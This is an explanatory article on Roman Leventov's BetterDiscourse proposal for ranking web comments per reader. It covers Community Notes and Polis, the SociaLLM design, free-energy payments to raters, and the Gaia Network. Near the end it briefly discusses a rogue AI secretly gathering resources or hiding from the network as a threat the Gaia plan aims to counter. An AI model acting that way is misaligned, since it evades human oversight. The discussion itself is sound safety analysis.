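# Roman Leventov's proposal for ordering online comments for each reader

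## What did Leventov propose, and how would the comments be ordered?

Roman Leventov proposed a browser extension, provisionally called BetterDiscourse, that would sort the comments on any website separately for each reader, putting those they are likely to learn from at the top. He posted the proposal on 6 December 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, and on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day. Leventov is an independent researcher who writes about intelligence, agency and AI alignment. He is also a founding member of the Gaia Consortium, which wants to build a decentralised system to help people make sense of the world and make decisions together. His design was a few weeks old when he posted it, and he asked for feedback and collaborators.

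Many comment sections show everyone the same order, often based on votes. Social media feeds are personal, but *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes how most of them favour whatever is most likely to draw clicks, likes and replies. Leventov also wanted a personal order, but one based on how much each comment would improve the reader's understanding.

### The problem

*Proposal for improving the global online discourse through personalised comment ordering* (Leventov, 2023) starts from three complaints. Social media promote tribalism and polarisation. Communities drift towards groupthink, even those founded for rational discussion. Supporters of the author or featured pundit frequently dominate the comments under articles and YouTube videos, so readers who want reasoned criticism have to search for it.

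Leventov offered no data for these claims. The third complaint is the easiest to believe, since the people who vote under a video are mostly those who chose to watch it. Some evidence also suggests that votes track quality only loosely. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) examined online peer-support forums for mental health, using a language model to score the comments. Sorting by those scores instead of by the platform's own ranking would have raised the quality of the top comment by up to 39%. Comments in the top tenth of the platform's ranking were on average worse than those in the next tenth. However, support forums differ from the comments under a political video, and a general quality score is the same for every reader.

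### How Community Notes and Polis find agreement

Leventov's fourth complaint was about the best-known attempts at a remedy, which rank by approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Researchers call this method bridging.

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to a post that may mislead, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since started similar programmes, according to Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. The core of the method is an equation that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues published in *Birdwatch* (2022):

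predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system infers a viewpoint number for each rater and each note solely from the pattern of ratings. When the two numbers have the same sign, the last term raises the predicted rating; when the signs differ, it lowers the rating. The fitting procedure penalises the leniency and helpfulness terms five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, so it attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint first. A note liked by only one camp therefore keeps a low helpfulness score, while a note liked by raters at opposite ends gets a higher one, because viewpoint can't explain their agreement. In the 2022 version, a note needed a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to be labelled "currently rated helpful".

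That number is the same for every reader. Wojcik and colleagues pointed out that recommender systems normally use this kind of equation to personalise, but Community Notes discards the personal part. Restoring it would not give Leventov what he wanted, because the viewpoint term is high when a note suits the reader's side, and ranking by it would produce an echo chamber.

Polis works on opinions instead of fact-checks. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains that the software codes these votes as +1, −1 and 0, compresses the table of votes into a two-dimensional map of opinion, and divides the people on the map into two to five groups. For each statement, it then estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees, and multiplies those probabilities.

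Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects the smaller group. In an invented example, 95% of group A and 25% of group B agree with one statement, while 60% of each group agrees with another. If the groups are the same size, each statement has 60% support overall. But the products are about 0.24 and 0.36, so the second statement ranks higher.

In 2015 Polis ran a conversation in Taiwan about whether and how Uber should operate there. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 remained after the software dropped those who had cast fewer than seven votes. They fell into two groups, for and against Uber, but both groups put safety first and wanted drivers to carry liability insurance.

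### Is common ground low in information?

Leventov objected that Community Notes, Polis and a Polis variant called Viewpoints.xyz all look for whatever divides people least. He called such points "by definition low-information", since most people in the discussion probably accept them already. In a reply under the post, Leventov described happily upvoting many reasonable comments, as most people do, even though they carry little information for a reader who already holds the same position.

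This is hard to dispute as a description of upvoting, but as a description of Community Notes it conflates finding a note helpful with already knowing what it says. A volunteer who rates a note as helpful found it worth reading, but its content may have been new to them when they read it. The raters are also a small group compared with the people who read the note afterwards.

The evidence goes against the "by definition", since those readers had not all been on board already. Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, showed random samples of Twitter users a misleading tweet either alone or with a note that the algorithm had scored highly. In the April 2022 survey, people who saw the note were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim and 36% less likely to answer "not sure". The share who strongly disagreed rose from 29% to 44%.

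An experiment from outside the company gives Leventov rather more support. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading, and used real notes that people of differing viewpoints had rated as helpful. Without any fact-check, participants rated the misleading posts 0.73 on average, on a scale from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (misleading). Notes raised that rating by 9.6 percentage points, and a flag attributed to experts, with no explanation, raised it by 7.1. So many readers were already suspicious, and the text of the notes added only 2.5 points to the effect of a flag. According to the review *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), the data on notes as a remedy for misinformation were still insufficient.

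Polis is a better target for the complaint, because "agree" does express the voter's own opinion. Probably few people in the Taiwanese conversation learned from the consensus list that insurance is a good idea. But they could learn that the other camp thought so too, which people are often wrong about. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, asked 3,357 Americans which hateful posts they would remove from a social media platform, and which posts they thought a typical Democrat or Republican would remove. The two parties largely agreed on which kinds of speech most deserved removal, though Democrats wanted more of it removed overall. Yet Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black people, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts attacking White people. Ovadya and Thorburn say bridging can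 close this "perception gap", which changes a reader's beliefs about other people but not the reader's own position.

Such news loses value with repetition, since a reader who already knows that the other side also wants insured drivers learns little from a second statement to that effect. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), which favours bridging, similarly warns that bridging systems built on language models may promote generic, broadly appealing comments with little substance. Wojcik and colleagues conceded that Community Notes could, in an extreme case, work best on trivial topics, although they had seen it produce good notes on contentious ones. Leventov had identified a real weakness but overstated it. Besides looking for agreement, Polis highlights the statements that most divide the groups, which a reader can use to find out what the opposition thinks.

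### The design

A reader would install the extension, and new buttons would appear beside the comments on Reddit, YouTube and X. At a later stage BetterDiscourse might host comments for pages that have none, such as New York Times articles or videos whose owners have switched comments off. The buttons carry reactions, four favourable and four unfavourable, in pairs:

| Favourable reaction | Counterpart |
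|---|---|
| Insightful, interesting or surprising | Nothing new |
| Clarifying | Unclear/Muddled |
| Mind-changing | Disagree |
| Reconciling | Combative/Inflaming |

LessWrong already offered similar reactions. In the Effective Altruism Forum version, Leventov thought LessWrong had too many, and that these eight plus an ordinary upvote and downvote would be enough. None of the eight is for marking a comment as true or false. The third pair is odd because a reader can disagree with a comment and still find it the most useful on the page, and a reader who already agreed has no reason to press either button.

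The system would keep a reader state, a running numerical summary of one person's knowledge of various fields, beliefs, current interests, and ethical and aesthetic preferences. Leventov proposed to hold it in a state-space model, which carries a compact hidden state through a sequence and updates it at every step.

The predictive model estimates how the reader would react to a comment that the reader has not yet seen. It takes four inputs:

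- the reader state;
- the comment's text, in the form of an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent meaning;
- the votes the comment has received on the host site;
- any reactions that other BetterDiscourse users have already given it.

Its output is the set of expected reactions, and the extension sorts the comments by some combination of them.

The transition model then takes the current reader state, the embedding of what the reader has just seen, and the reader's actual reaction, and produces the next state. If the reader presses nothing, the model also uses that as input. Because the state changes, the order of comments should change too, so a point that was new to the reader in the morning should rank lower by evening. Leventov hypothesized that a few dozen reactions would be enough to estimate a new reader's state.

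The models would be open source and run on the reader's own device, where the reader state would also stay. Leventov thought the extension would be very valuable even in this purely local form, which would use only each reader's own reactions.

Leventov also proposed pooling readers' reactions to recover what he called the "collaborative filtration power" of Community Notes and Polis. Servers named Story Nodes would gather reactions from active users and work out a shared order for people who had just arrived or never reacted. If several readers with similar states reacted favourably to a comment that their own models had not predicted they would like, the system could show it earlier to other readers in the same cluster, overriding their models' predictions.

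Leventov did not specify how many readers this rule requires or how similar they must be. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the promise to keep reader states local. Determining that two people belong to the same cluster requires comparing their states, and Leventov's post describes no way to do that while both states stay on their owners' machines.

### A worked example

The post never said how to turn eight expected reactions into one order. The nearest thing to an answer came in the discussion below it, when a commenter asked whether the tool might make polarisation worse. Leventov replied that it could, for example, rank comments by this score:

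score = expected "Insightful" × expected "Changed my mind"

A reader either gives a reaction or does not, so each expected value is the probability that the reader gives that reaction. For example, a reader who supports free city buses has just watched a video in favour of them, which has four comments underneath. All the figures here are invented.

| Comment | Upvotes | "Insightful" | "Changed my mind" | Score |
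|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular agreement ("Exactly right!") | 900 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Insult aimed at opponents | 150 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| New evidence in favour | 120 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Rebuttal with sources | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The table lists the comments by upvotes, with the cheer first and the rebuttal last. The formula puts the rebuttal first, the new evidence second, the cheer third and the insult last. For this reader, it makes the criticism easy to find, as Leventov wanted.

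Another reader may see the comments in a different order. Someone who opposes free buses may already know the rebuttal well, giving it a score of, say, 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003, and find the new evidence awkward, giving it, say, 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. That person would see the evidence first. The first reader's order would also change over time. Once the rebuttal has changed that reader's mind, the transition model should update the reader's state, and the score of another comment citing the same sources might fall from 0.18 to almost zero.

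Leventov's proposal would keep upvotes alongside the score. Votes and reactions would be recorded separately, so a reader could switch between the most popular comments and the most informative ones.

Multiplying the two probabilities understates the chance that the reader will use both labels, because the labels tend to go together. If everyone whose mind the rebuttal changed also called it insightful, that chance would be 0.30 rather than 0.18. More important for the ranking, a low value for either probability makes the whole score low. The new evidence is the most likely of the four comments to strike the first reader as insightful, but it ranks below the rebuttal because it supports what the reader already believes. A comment that teaches someone a great deal without shifting their opinion will always score poorly.

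A fifth comment might explain that the video counts only lost fares while the rebuttal counts the whole cost of running the buses, so the two sets of figures do not conflict. If its probabilities are 0.80 for "Clarifying", 0.60 for "Reconciling", 0.25 for "Insightful" and 0.04 for "Changed my mind", its score is 0.01. That puts it third, far behind the rebuttal, though it may be the most helpful comment for the argument on that page. The calculation does not include "Clarifying", "Reconciling" or the unfavourable reactions, so abuse in a rebuttal would lower its score only if it also made the rebuttal less insightful or less persuasive.

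In the same reply, Leventov said that a good version of the tool would put reconciling comments, among others, first. The sample formula has no term for them. A weighted sum of all eight reactions could include one, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give reconciling a reader relative to persuading one, and Leventov proposed no weights.

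## Where would the training data, the ratings and the money come from?

To predict which comments a reader will find insightful or mind-changing, a model needs many examples of people making that judgment, but few websites ask them to. Leventov first planned to get these examples from LessWrong but changed the plan within three days.

### From LessWrong to public forums

LessWrong appealed to Leventov because its readers could already give all eight reactions. His original plan, which remains in the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Proposal for improving the global online discourse through personalised comment ordering*, was to display those reactions permanently beside each comment, with LessWrong's help. The site already had buttons for voting and for agreeing or disagreeing, so it would need only three more pairs of buttons, and he expected its readers to use them often. LessWrong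 was also small enough that a modest number of active raters could show whether pooled reactions helped everyone else.

This data would train only a small and fairly weak model. To improve it, BetterDiscourse would have to keep retraining it on data from its own users, but their reader states were supposed to stay on their devices. Leventov mentioned federated learning, in which each device trains a copy of the model and sends back only the changes, and differential privacy, which adds noise so that nobody can recover one person's data from the result. He was no expert in either, but he expected that an arrangement like this would work.

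In the discussion he raised a more basic problem, which was that a model trained on LessWrong would probably overfit to the site's topics, language and worldviews, and do badly on, for example, political arguments in Portuguese. On 9 December he rewrote the plan in the LessWrong version so that it no longer depended on LessWrong.

The new plan starts with public discussion threads in which people keep the same username and every message has a time stamp. Training would go as follows:

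1. An existing language model turns every message into an embedding.
2. The predictive model guesses the embedding of the next message in a thread, using the earlier messages and the current state of the person about to write.
3. When that person has posted, the transition model updates their state.

Nobody has to label the training data, because the model learns by predicting what someone will say next. A model that can do this has probably learned something about what that person believes, and Leventov expected the model's state to encode it. He ruled out fine-tuning a model for each person because that takes far more data than the few comments or reactions a new user would supply.

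However, the threads only show how people write, and many of the readers the extension is meant for never post. Leventov therefore added a second stage, in which the models would learn to predict reactions and to take them as input. They would train on the ratings that volunteers give to Community Notes. X publishes the Community Notes data and code, as *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) notes.

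### Do the Community Notes ratings match the eight reactions?

Leventov thought the ratings were similar enough to the eight reactions in his proposal to provide "a decent training signal". They match some of those reactions well, but not the ones he needed most.

A contributor rates a note's overall helpfulness and then ticks reasons. In a September 2025 rating on Birdwatch Archive, a website that displays individual records, someone found a note helpful because it was clear, had good sources and gave important context. A record there from 29 October 2023, five weeks before Leventov's post, has the same kind of fields. Some columns in these records are no longer used. According to the change log in Birdwatch's *Download data*, the programme dropped its question about agreement and retired the tags "informative", "empathetic" and "unique context".

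| Leventov's reaction | Closest field in the ratings | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Insightful, interesting or surprising | "Important context"; formerly "informative" and "unique context" | Partial |
| Nothing new | None | None |
| Clarifying | "Clear" | Good |
| Unclear/Muddled | "Hard to understand" | Good |
| Mind-changing | None | None |
| Disagree | "Incorrect"; formerly "disagree" | Partial |
| Reconciling | "Unbiased language"; formerly "empathetic" | Weak |
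| Combative/Inflaming | "Argumentative or biased" | Good |

A model can therefore learn from the ratings to recognise clear and civil writing. But Leventov's sample score multiplied "Insightful" by "Changed my mind", and the ratings include only a rough substitute for the first and none for the second. They also can't show whether a reader already knew what a note said, which was his main complaint about ranking by agreement.

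Partisanship is another difficulty. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* cites earlier research in which contributors tended to rate notes by members of their own party as helpful. Community Notes corrects for this, but a personal model trained on the raw ratings would probably learn the rater's viewpoint, because that helps predict their ratings. Leventov did not discuss this problem, but he did foresee that notes often contain links, so someone would have to download the linked pages and have a powerful language model summarise them.

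A developer would also have trouble connecting the two stages, because the published ratings identify each rater by a long code instead of a username and so can't be matched with the same person's ordinary posts. The plan assumes that a state learned from someone's writing predicts how they react as a reader. The data could not test this, though it could show how well past ratings predict new ones.

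### SociaLLM

On 19 December, in *SociaLLM*, Leventov expanded the first training stage into a design for a whole language model. The design builds on Mamba, a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao had introduced that month in *Mamba* (2023).

Most language models use self-attention, which compares each word with all the words before it. The work grows with roughly the square of the text's length, so several years of one person's posts become very expensive to process. Mamba carries forward a state of fixed size instead. In outline, the update that *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes is:

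new state = decay factor × old state + contribution of the new input

The decay factor lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input. It sets how much earlier information the model keeps, from very little near 0 to nearly everything near 1. This lets the model ignore small talk and make room for something important. Computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and *Mamba* reported that performance on real data kept improving with sequences of up to a million items.

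SociaLLM would use such blocks to follow three streams of messages:

- the current conversation, which ordinary language models also follow;
- everything a particular user has written, plus what they have read, which Leventov approximated as the one to ten messages before each of theirs;
- the messages that this user has read from one particular other person.

The blocks for the user and for the other person would keep separate states but share weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Their states would then have the same structure, which Leventov wanted so that he could measure how much information a message carries between two people. He also hoped that sharing weights would lead the model to represent itself and others similarly, which some AI safety researchers call self-other overlap.

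He estimated that training would cost about twice as much as for an ordinary language model if the data were one-to-one dialogues, and 10 to 15 times as much for chat rooms and forums. Forums cost more because the data has to be rearranged from the point of view of every pair of users, and in a busy forum many people talk to many others. Comment ordering needs forum data, so the higher estimate applies.

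A commenter estimated that training SociaLLM would cost $3.3 million to $33 million, based on the 3.3 million hours of processor time Meta had used to train its Llama 2 models, at about $1 an hour. Leventov's own multipliers, applied to the same total, would give about $7 million to $50 million. Meta's total covers a family of models, and a small SociaLLM would cost much less. But the grant Leventov had in mind, from an OpenAI programme for research on AI agents, was worth at most $100,000, which would pay for about 3% of Meta's hours.

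The commenter suggested fine-tuning an existing model instead. Marc Carauleanu, who was working on self-other overlap, doubted that SociaLLM could compete with leading models because its architecture was unusual and suitable data was scarce. Leventov accepted both concerns and proposed a hybrid. Ordinary self-attention blocks, trained on any text, would handle the current conversation, and perhaps one or two state-space blocks would track the people. He suspected that the state-space blocks could not simply be added to a finished model such as Llama, and that both kinds of block would have to be trained together. He said the hybrid would lower the cost, but not by how much.

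Leventov had never trained a deep-learning model and expected a solo application to fail. He looked for a co-investigator to join a project of up to eight months and wanted to find one by 15 January, five days before the application deadline. When a reader asked whether SociaLLM already existed, he changed the title and added a footnote saying that it had not been trained "or even designed in detail".

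### Who would pay, and who would earn?

Leventov saw careful rating as work and wanted to pay for it with a digital token, like the one the Brave browser uses to reward people for their attention. The money would pass through the Story Nodes, the servers that pool reactions to one article, video or other item.

An operator who expects an item to become popular, such as a new video from a large YouTube channel, opens a Story Node for it. Raters send in their reactions. People who want well-ordered comments without rating any themselves pay the node in tokens, which are shared among the raters who reacted "well". When interest dies down, the operator closes the node and has no lasting storage costs. Different groups could run nodes for the same content. In the discussion, Leventov imagined LessWrong readers who were tired of AI safety setting up a node that favoured "good old rationality content".

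Customers would buy what Leventov called "the best consensus sorting". This shared order has to serve people whose states the system doesn't know, so it can't be as personal as the order active raters get from their own models. Those raters might have little reason to buy anything. Pages with small audiences might never get a node, because an operator could not expect to recover the cost.

Users could also sell their reactions to content platforms and to market and political researchers, or donate them to scientists. Keeping the reader state on the user's device would then protect their privacy less than it seems to, because a list of the arguments they rejected or found persuasive reveals much of what the state contains.

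Leventov was not sure the whole system would be worth its computing costs at the end of 2023, but he expected falling prices to solve this within a year or two. Commenters also raised doubts about demand. One thought a platform has to work for people with no financial stake in it before they will consider paying.

Some raters might volunteer. Another commenter described friends, highly educated Brazilians in their forties living abroad, who got together to debunk right-wing commentary on Instagram and news sites. Such people could supply many reactions quickly, but they would choose their targets by political side, and a node that relied on them would need to account for that.

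### How much is one reaction worth?

To stop people from earning tokens by clicking at random, Leventov wanted to pay for free energy reduction, which Leventov also made the unit of account in the Gaia Network. He described it as the difference in a Story Node's free energy before and after it receives a reaction, but gave no formula. The standard definition of variational free energy is:

F = E_q[ln q(z) − ln p(x, z)]

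Here x stands for the reactions the node has received, and z for what it can't observe directly, such as how useful a comment is to different kinds of reader. The node's model, p(x, z), gives the probability of each combination of the two. Its current beliefs about z are q(z), and E_q is an average over those beliefs. The same quantity can be written as:

F = −ln p(x) + KL[q(z) ‖ p(z | x)]

The first term is surprise, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The second measures how far the node's beliefs are from the best ones it could hold given the data, and is zero when they are the same. Low free energy therefore means the node's model fits the reactions well.

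Taken literally, Leventov's rule would not pay anyone. Each new reaction adds to the data the model has to explain, so if the node's beliefs are already the best available, its total free energy can't fall when a reaction arrives. To calculate a usable payment, the node has to test its forecasts from before and after the reaction against the same data. Later readers' reactions would be sensible data to use.

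In an invented example, a node forecasts a 0.5 chance that the next reader will find a comment insightful. A rater presses "Insightful", and the forecast rises to 0.7. If the next reader agrees, the node's surprise is log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.51 bits, instead of 1 bit under the old forecast, so the rater has contributed about 0.49 bits. If the next reader does not agree, the surprise is log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.74 bits, so the rater's contribution is about −0.74 bits. Over many readers, the reaction reduces the node's total surprise only if more than about 60% of them agree with it.

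The node updates its forecast using the rater's past habits. Suppose this rater presses "Insightful" on 70% of the comments that the next reader finds insightful and on 30% of the others. Bayes' rule then raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7. If the rater presses it on every comment, the forecast stays at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The gain is then zero whatever the next reader does, as Leventov said it should be. However, the node needs some history to detect this habit, so a new account might earn something from its first few clicks.

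The arithmetic also supports Leventov's prediction that people rating for income would look for comments with few reactions. If three equally reliable raters independently press "Insightful", the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.70, then 0.84, then 0.93. When the next reader agrees, the three raters earn about 0.49, 0.27 and 0.13 bits respectively. Leventov expected these raters to favour items that would still attract many readers, because a node would base its payments on the future revenue it expected.

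Leventov did not say whether a rater would have to wait for later readers before being paid. A node could pay at once, according to how much the reaction changed its estimates, which in the example is about 0.12 bits. But the rater would then be paid even if every later reader disagreed, and a dishonest reaction could earn as much as an honest one. Waiting would avoid this, but the node would then need a rule for whether bad raters lose tokens. He also did not say how operators and raters would divide the income, or who would issue the token.

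Even if the system waits for later readers, raters who praised a comment that sounds good but misleads would earn more as other readers were fooled too. Leventov recognized part of this problem and wrote in a footnote that credit given to such a comment should pass to the replies that rebut it. But in his main text he proposes paying people who rate comments, not people who write them, so it is unclear who would lose the credit and who would receive it. Someone would also have to decide whether a reply had rebutted the comment, and none of the eight reactions marks a comment as false. Leventov admitted that he had no complete plan for assigning credit.

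One commenter asked whether anyone knew how to train a system on free energy reduction. The commenter could think of a way to measure it, but not an affordable one. The toy case needs only two forecasts, but a real node would have to calculate what it would have predicted without each reaction, for every later reader, while hundreds of reactions affected one another. *SociaLLM* had not solved this either. Leventov wanted its blocks to output an energy for each state, but was "not sure how to engineer this", and suggested using the model's error in reconstructing its input instead.

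### Bots, webs of trust and comparisons

If people are paid for agreeing with later readers, one person can cheat by praising a comment and then confirming the praise from other accounts. Leventov proposed that some Story Nodes accept reactions only from people who can prove that they are human, for example through Worldcoin, which scans irises to give each person a single digital identity. He recognised that this would severely limit BetterDiscourse at first, because well under 1% of people had such an identity. Operators would pay for ordinary anti-fraud analysis to counter humans who cheated.

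Leventov did not want to exclude AI voters on principle. He was curious about how they would affect a discussion and speculated about "AI opinion leaders". But he saw that AI voters could take all the income from human raters. If they led to rampant spam or manipulation, nodes could require proof of humanness.

A commenter who was building a web of trust offered a different approach. OpenSats' *Web of Trust* traces the term to the early 1990s, when users of the encryption program PGP vouched for one another's keys. Nostr, a decentralised social network, now uses the idea against spam. A program reads the follow lists of the people a user follows, scores other accounts by how close they are in that network, and hides or demotes distant ones. Thousands of fake followers don't help a spammer if nobody near the user follows the spammer.

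The commenter argued that people would be more patient with a network of humans they respect than with an algorithm, and would feel more able to fix the network. The commenter also doubted that a model could identify experts from reactions alone, because experts are few and have many imitators. People, the commenter argued, can recognise an expert and say so explicitly. Leventov saw the two methods as complementary. A web of trust would decide who may take part and filter out spam, and his models would order what remained. He thought the web of trust might become a critical foundation for BetterDiscourse if Worldcoin spread too slowly.

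Someone would still have to build the trust network. mako yass, who wanted a similar one for highlighting passages on web pages, wrote that this "isn't necessarily easy" and benefits greatly from integration with other systems. The commenter in Leventov's thread pointed to *EigenKarma*, which builds a personal trust network from upvotes and could import someone's voting history from LessWrong. But the commenter thought older methods of spreading trust through a network would struggle with ten million users, and preferred to measure each account's distance from a few confirmed humans. Leventov suggested starting with a Telegram bot that would let people post in a chat only if existing members trusted them enough. Spam was a serious problem on Telegram, and each chat could benefit before the rest of the world joined. The commenter declined, not wanting to prolong the dominance of platforms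 that outsiders can't thoroughly change.

The same commenter wanted readers to compare comments, perhaps by dragging them into order, because people who can only like comments may like everything they see. Leventov found this too demanding, and said he never wanted to compare comments on LessWrong. He added that indiscriminate voters would earn nothing. That solves the problem for payments, but a reader who likes everything still gives their own model no information about their tastes. The commenter then suggested a compromise in which a like counts as a judgement that the comment is better than each one the reader saw and did not like. The extension could collect these comparisons from ordinary clicks if it recorded which comments the reader had looked at.

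## How does the proposal connect with the Gaia Network and the AI transition?

Leventov developed BetterDiscourse in discussions with Rafael Kaufmann and Connor McCormick of Digital Gaia, a company that made software for farms and conservation projects. He thanked both at the end of *Proposal for improving the global online discourse through personalised comment ordering*. All three belonged to the Gaia Consortium. On 20 December 2023, two weeks after the proposal, Leventov and Kaufmann published a plan for the Gaia Network, a system in which a program for sorting comments would be one small part.

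The Gaia Network was meant to make the AI transition safer, meaning the shift to an economy in which AI systems do much of the work and make many of the decisions. Leventov wrote very little about this in the BetterDiscourse post. He suggested that readers might donate their reactions to alignment researchers, and that debates between AI systems might use the same mechanics. He made the argument linking comment sections to AI risk in what he wrote over the following weeks.

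### Models instead of web pages

In *Gaia Network*, Leventov and Kaufmann (2023) presented their plan as a practical route to the Open Agency Architecture, proposed by the researcher known as Davidad. Under that proposal, AI systems close to human level would help build a detailed simulation of the world, which developers would use to verify formally that an AI respects people's broad preferences and avoids catastrophe. Leventov and Kaufmann doubted that anyone would finish such a project before AI became dangerous, and wanted to start with existing software and ordinary economic incentives.

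The Gaia Network would resemble the web, with probabilistic models in place of pages. Each model has a target, which can be a single thing, such as a field or a person, or a whole class, such as all farms. A machine-readable description specifies the target, the data the model receives about it, and any equipment the model controls. A program that holds such a model, called a Gaia agent, observes the target, updates the model, and takes or recommends actions.

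Anyone could publish a rival model of the same target on the Gaia Network, and users would choose whichever model made the best predictions for them. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, have to settle on one article for each subject.

The models would also learn from one another. The follow-up, *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* (2024), gives the example of a plant geneticist who is testing a new strain of maize and needs a starting estimate of how much it will raise yields. The network finds every published study that estimated it and combines the results into a "sort of weighted average". The geneticist's own result then joins the pool, while the raw data stay private.

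As an invented example, suppose one study puts the gain at 10%, give or take 2 points, and another puts it at 16%, give or take 4. A standard method weights each estimate by one over its squared uncertainty, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/16:

pooled estimate = (10 × 1/4 + 16 × 1/16) / (1/4 + 1/16) = 11.2%

A user who suspects the second study is poor might halve its weight and get about 10.7%, so two people could get different answers from the same studies. Leventov and Kaufmann expected these differences to shrink as evidence about each study's quality built up.

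Each model would credit the studies it used according to how much they reduced free energy, the same measure Story Nodes would use to pay raters. The model receiving a study would calculate this credit, so the same study could be valuable to one user and worthless to another. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leventov called this "subjective value" and expected trade to set exchange rates between different users' units. He and Kaufmann had acknowledged in the original plan that turning these accounts into prices would take more work.

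BetterDiscourse would fit this scheme fairly well. Its target is one reader, its data are that reader's reactions, and the action it recommends is an order of comments. Leventov and Kaufmann preferred Bayesian models but thought the network could also work with state-space models that estimate an energy. Leventov wanted SociaLLM to be a model of this second kind.

The proposal fits the Gaia Network less well when it comes to correcting mistakes. Leventov and Kaufmann wanted to connect every model to a real system so that its predictions would be continually tested. If a farm model overestimates the yield, the harvest will expose the error. A comment model has no such test, because it learns only from readers' reactions. Free energy reduction would reward the farm model for knowledge of crops and the comment model for knowledge of readers' opinions, although the unit would be the same.

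### The Fangorn prototype

Digital Gaia built a partial version of the network in the first half of 2023 and named it Fangorn. Each node was a Gaia agent for one piece of land. It chose a suitable model and data, estimated the model's parameters, forecast the state of the land and, if the model allowed, recommended what to do. It then shared its estimates with other nodes.

The developers used GPT-4 to turn scientific literature, field reports and expert advice into code for these models. The data came from satellites and the farming projects' own reports. Digital Gaia's main partner was Savimbo, an organisation that manages community-led projects in Colombia. Donors and buyers of environmental credits could use Fangorn's assessments of each project's past and expected performance to decide which projects to fund.

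In the discussion under the plan, Kaufmann wrote that the pilot had worked so well that its users kept calling to ask for a finished product. He did not say how accurate its forecasts were. Digital Gaia lacked the money to finish the product. Kaufmann also cautioned that the company had not fully implemented or validated two parts of the design, the economics based on free energy and the models for deciding whom to trust. He thought a small, controlled pilot could manage without them, but that they would matter at scale.

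Fangorn is some evidence that a program can combine local models and share their estimates. It did not test whether free energy reduction is a workable basis for paying people, or whether the system can resist cheating. BetterDiscourse would need a workable payment method and resistance to cheating as soon as it started paying strangers.

The missing trust models also matter for Leventov and Kaufmann's more general argument that the Gaia Network would converge on the truth even if people flooded it with bad models. Old contributions would stay on record, so agents could later give the bad ones less weight. Leventov and Kaufmann even thought that exposure to more bad models would make the network more robust, as exposure to germs can strengthen an immune system. But agents would need some way to recognise a bad model, and that was one of the parts the pilot had not validated. Leventov and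 Kaufmann described their evidence for this argument as indirect and said they were working on direct evidence.

### From comment sections to AI risk

Leventov first linked comments to coordination on 14 December 2023, under a LessWrong post about for-profit companies that might advance AI alignment. He suggested building businesses around coordination problems. Farmers could coordinate what they plant, factories could time their production to suit the power grid, and families could pool their savings to access better investments. He also listed attention to comments, for which he wanted a collaborative rating system that kept each person's share of the work manageable.

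Nobody can read every comment in a comment section, and a commenter on the BetterDiscourse proposal pointed out that people tend to vote on comments that already have the most votes. Leventov's payment scheme would spread rating effort more evenly by drawing raters to neglected comments.

He made the second link in the discussion of the Gaia plan, where he gave examples of possible Gaia agents. One would recommend things to read, using information from other agents, including one that "predicts the personalised information value of the comments on the web". He also imagined versions for families, teams and organisations. A team's agent could make sure that members didn't all read the same things but still had something in common to discuss.

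Together, his comments and the two Gaia posts make the following argument:

1. Start-ups build useful apps for farming, energy, finance, reading and other purposes. They work separately at first, because a network with few models on it would offer them little.
2. As the apps grow, their owners find that information from other fields would improve their predictions. Negotiating every exchange separately is expensive, so they adopt a shared protocol, much as banks use SWIFT for transfers.
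3. The connected models form a loose model of the world as a whole. People, companies and AI systems can use it to see how their plans would affect one another.
4. Coordination becomes easier, and an AI system finds it harder to do great harm unnoticed.

Leventov called the third step a "world model merge" and said the Gaia Consortium was betting on it to reduce multipolar risks. These risks come from having many competing AI developers and systems. For example, companies may neglect safety to keep up with their rivals.

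Leventov and Kaufmann described two ways the network could prevent harm. One was to check an AI's plans before it took a high-stakes action. A program would use the network's models to simulate the consequences and compare them with the preferences and safety limits that users had already supplied. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had proposed a single large "AI scientist" for this job. According to the primer, the network could do it in a distributed way, making safety a "fringe benefit" of tools people already had reasons to use.

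The other was a safety net in case nobody finished such a checking system in time. If a significant part of the economy ran through the network, its transparency would leave a rogue AI fewer ways to gather resources in secret.

The first two steps are easier to believe than the last. Companies have an obvious reason to want better forecasts, but an AI with something to hide, or its owner, could stay off the network. It is also hard to see how the network could be transparent enough to expose a rogue AI while its members keep their data private. For example, an updated estimate of maize yields doesn't show what its sender plans to do. Leventov later pointed to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. They could show that someone had done a calculation correctly, but they can't detect activity that nobody reports.

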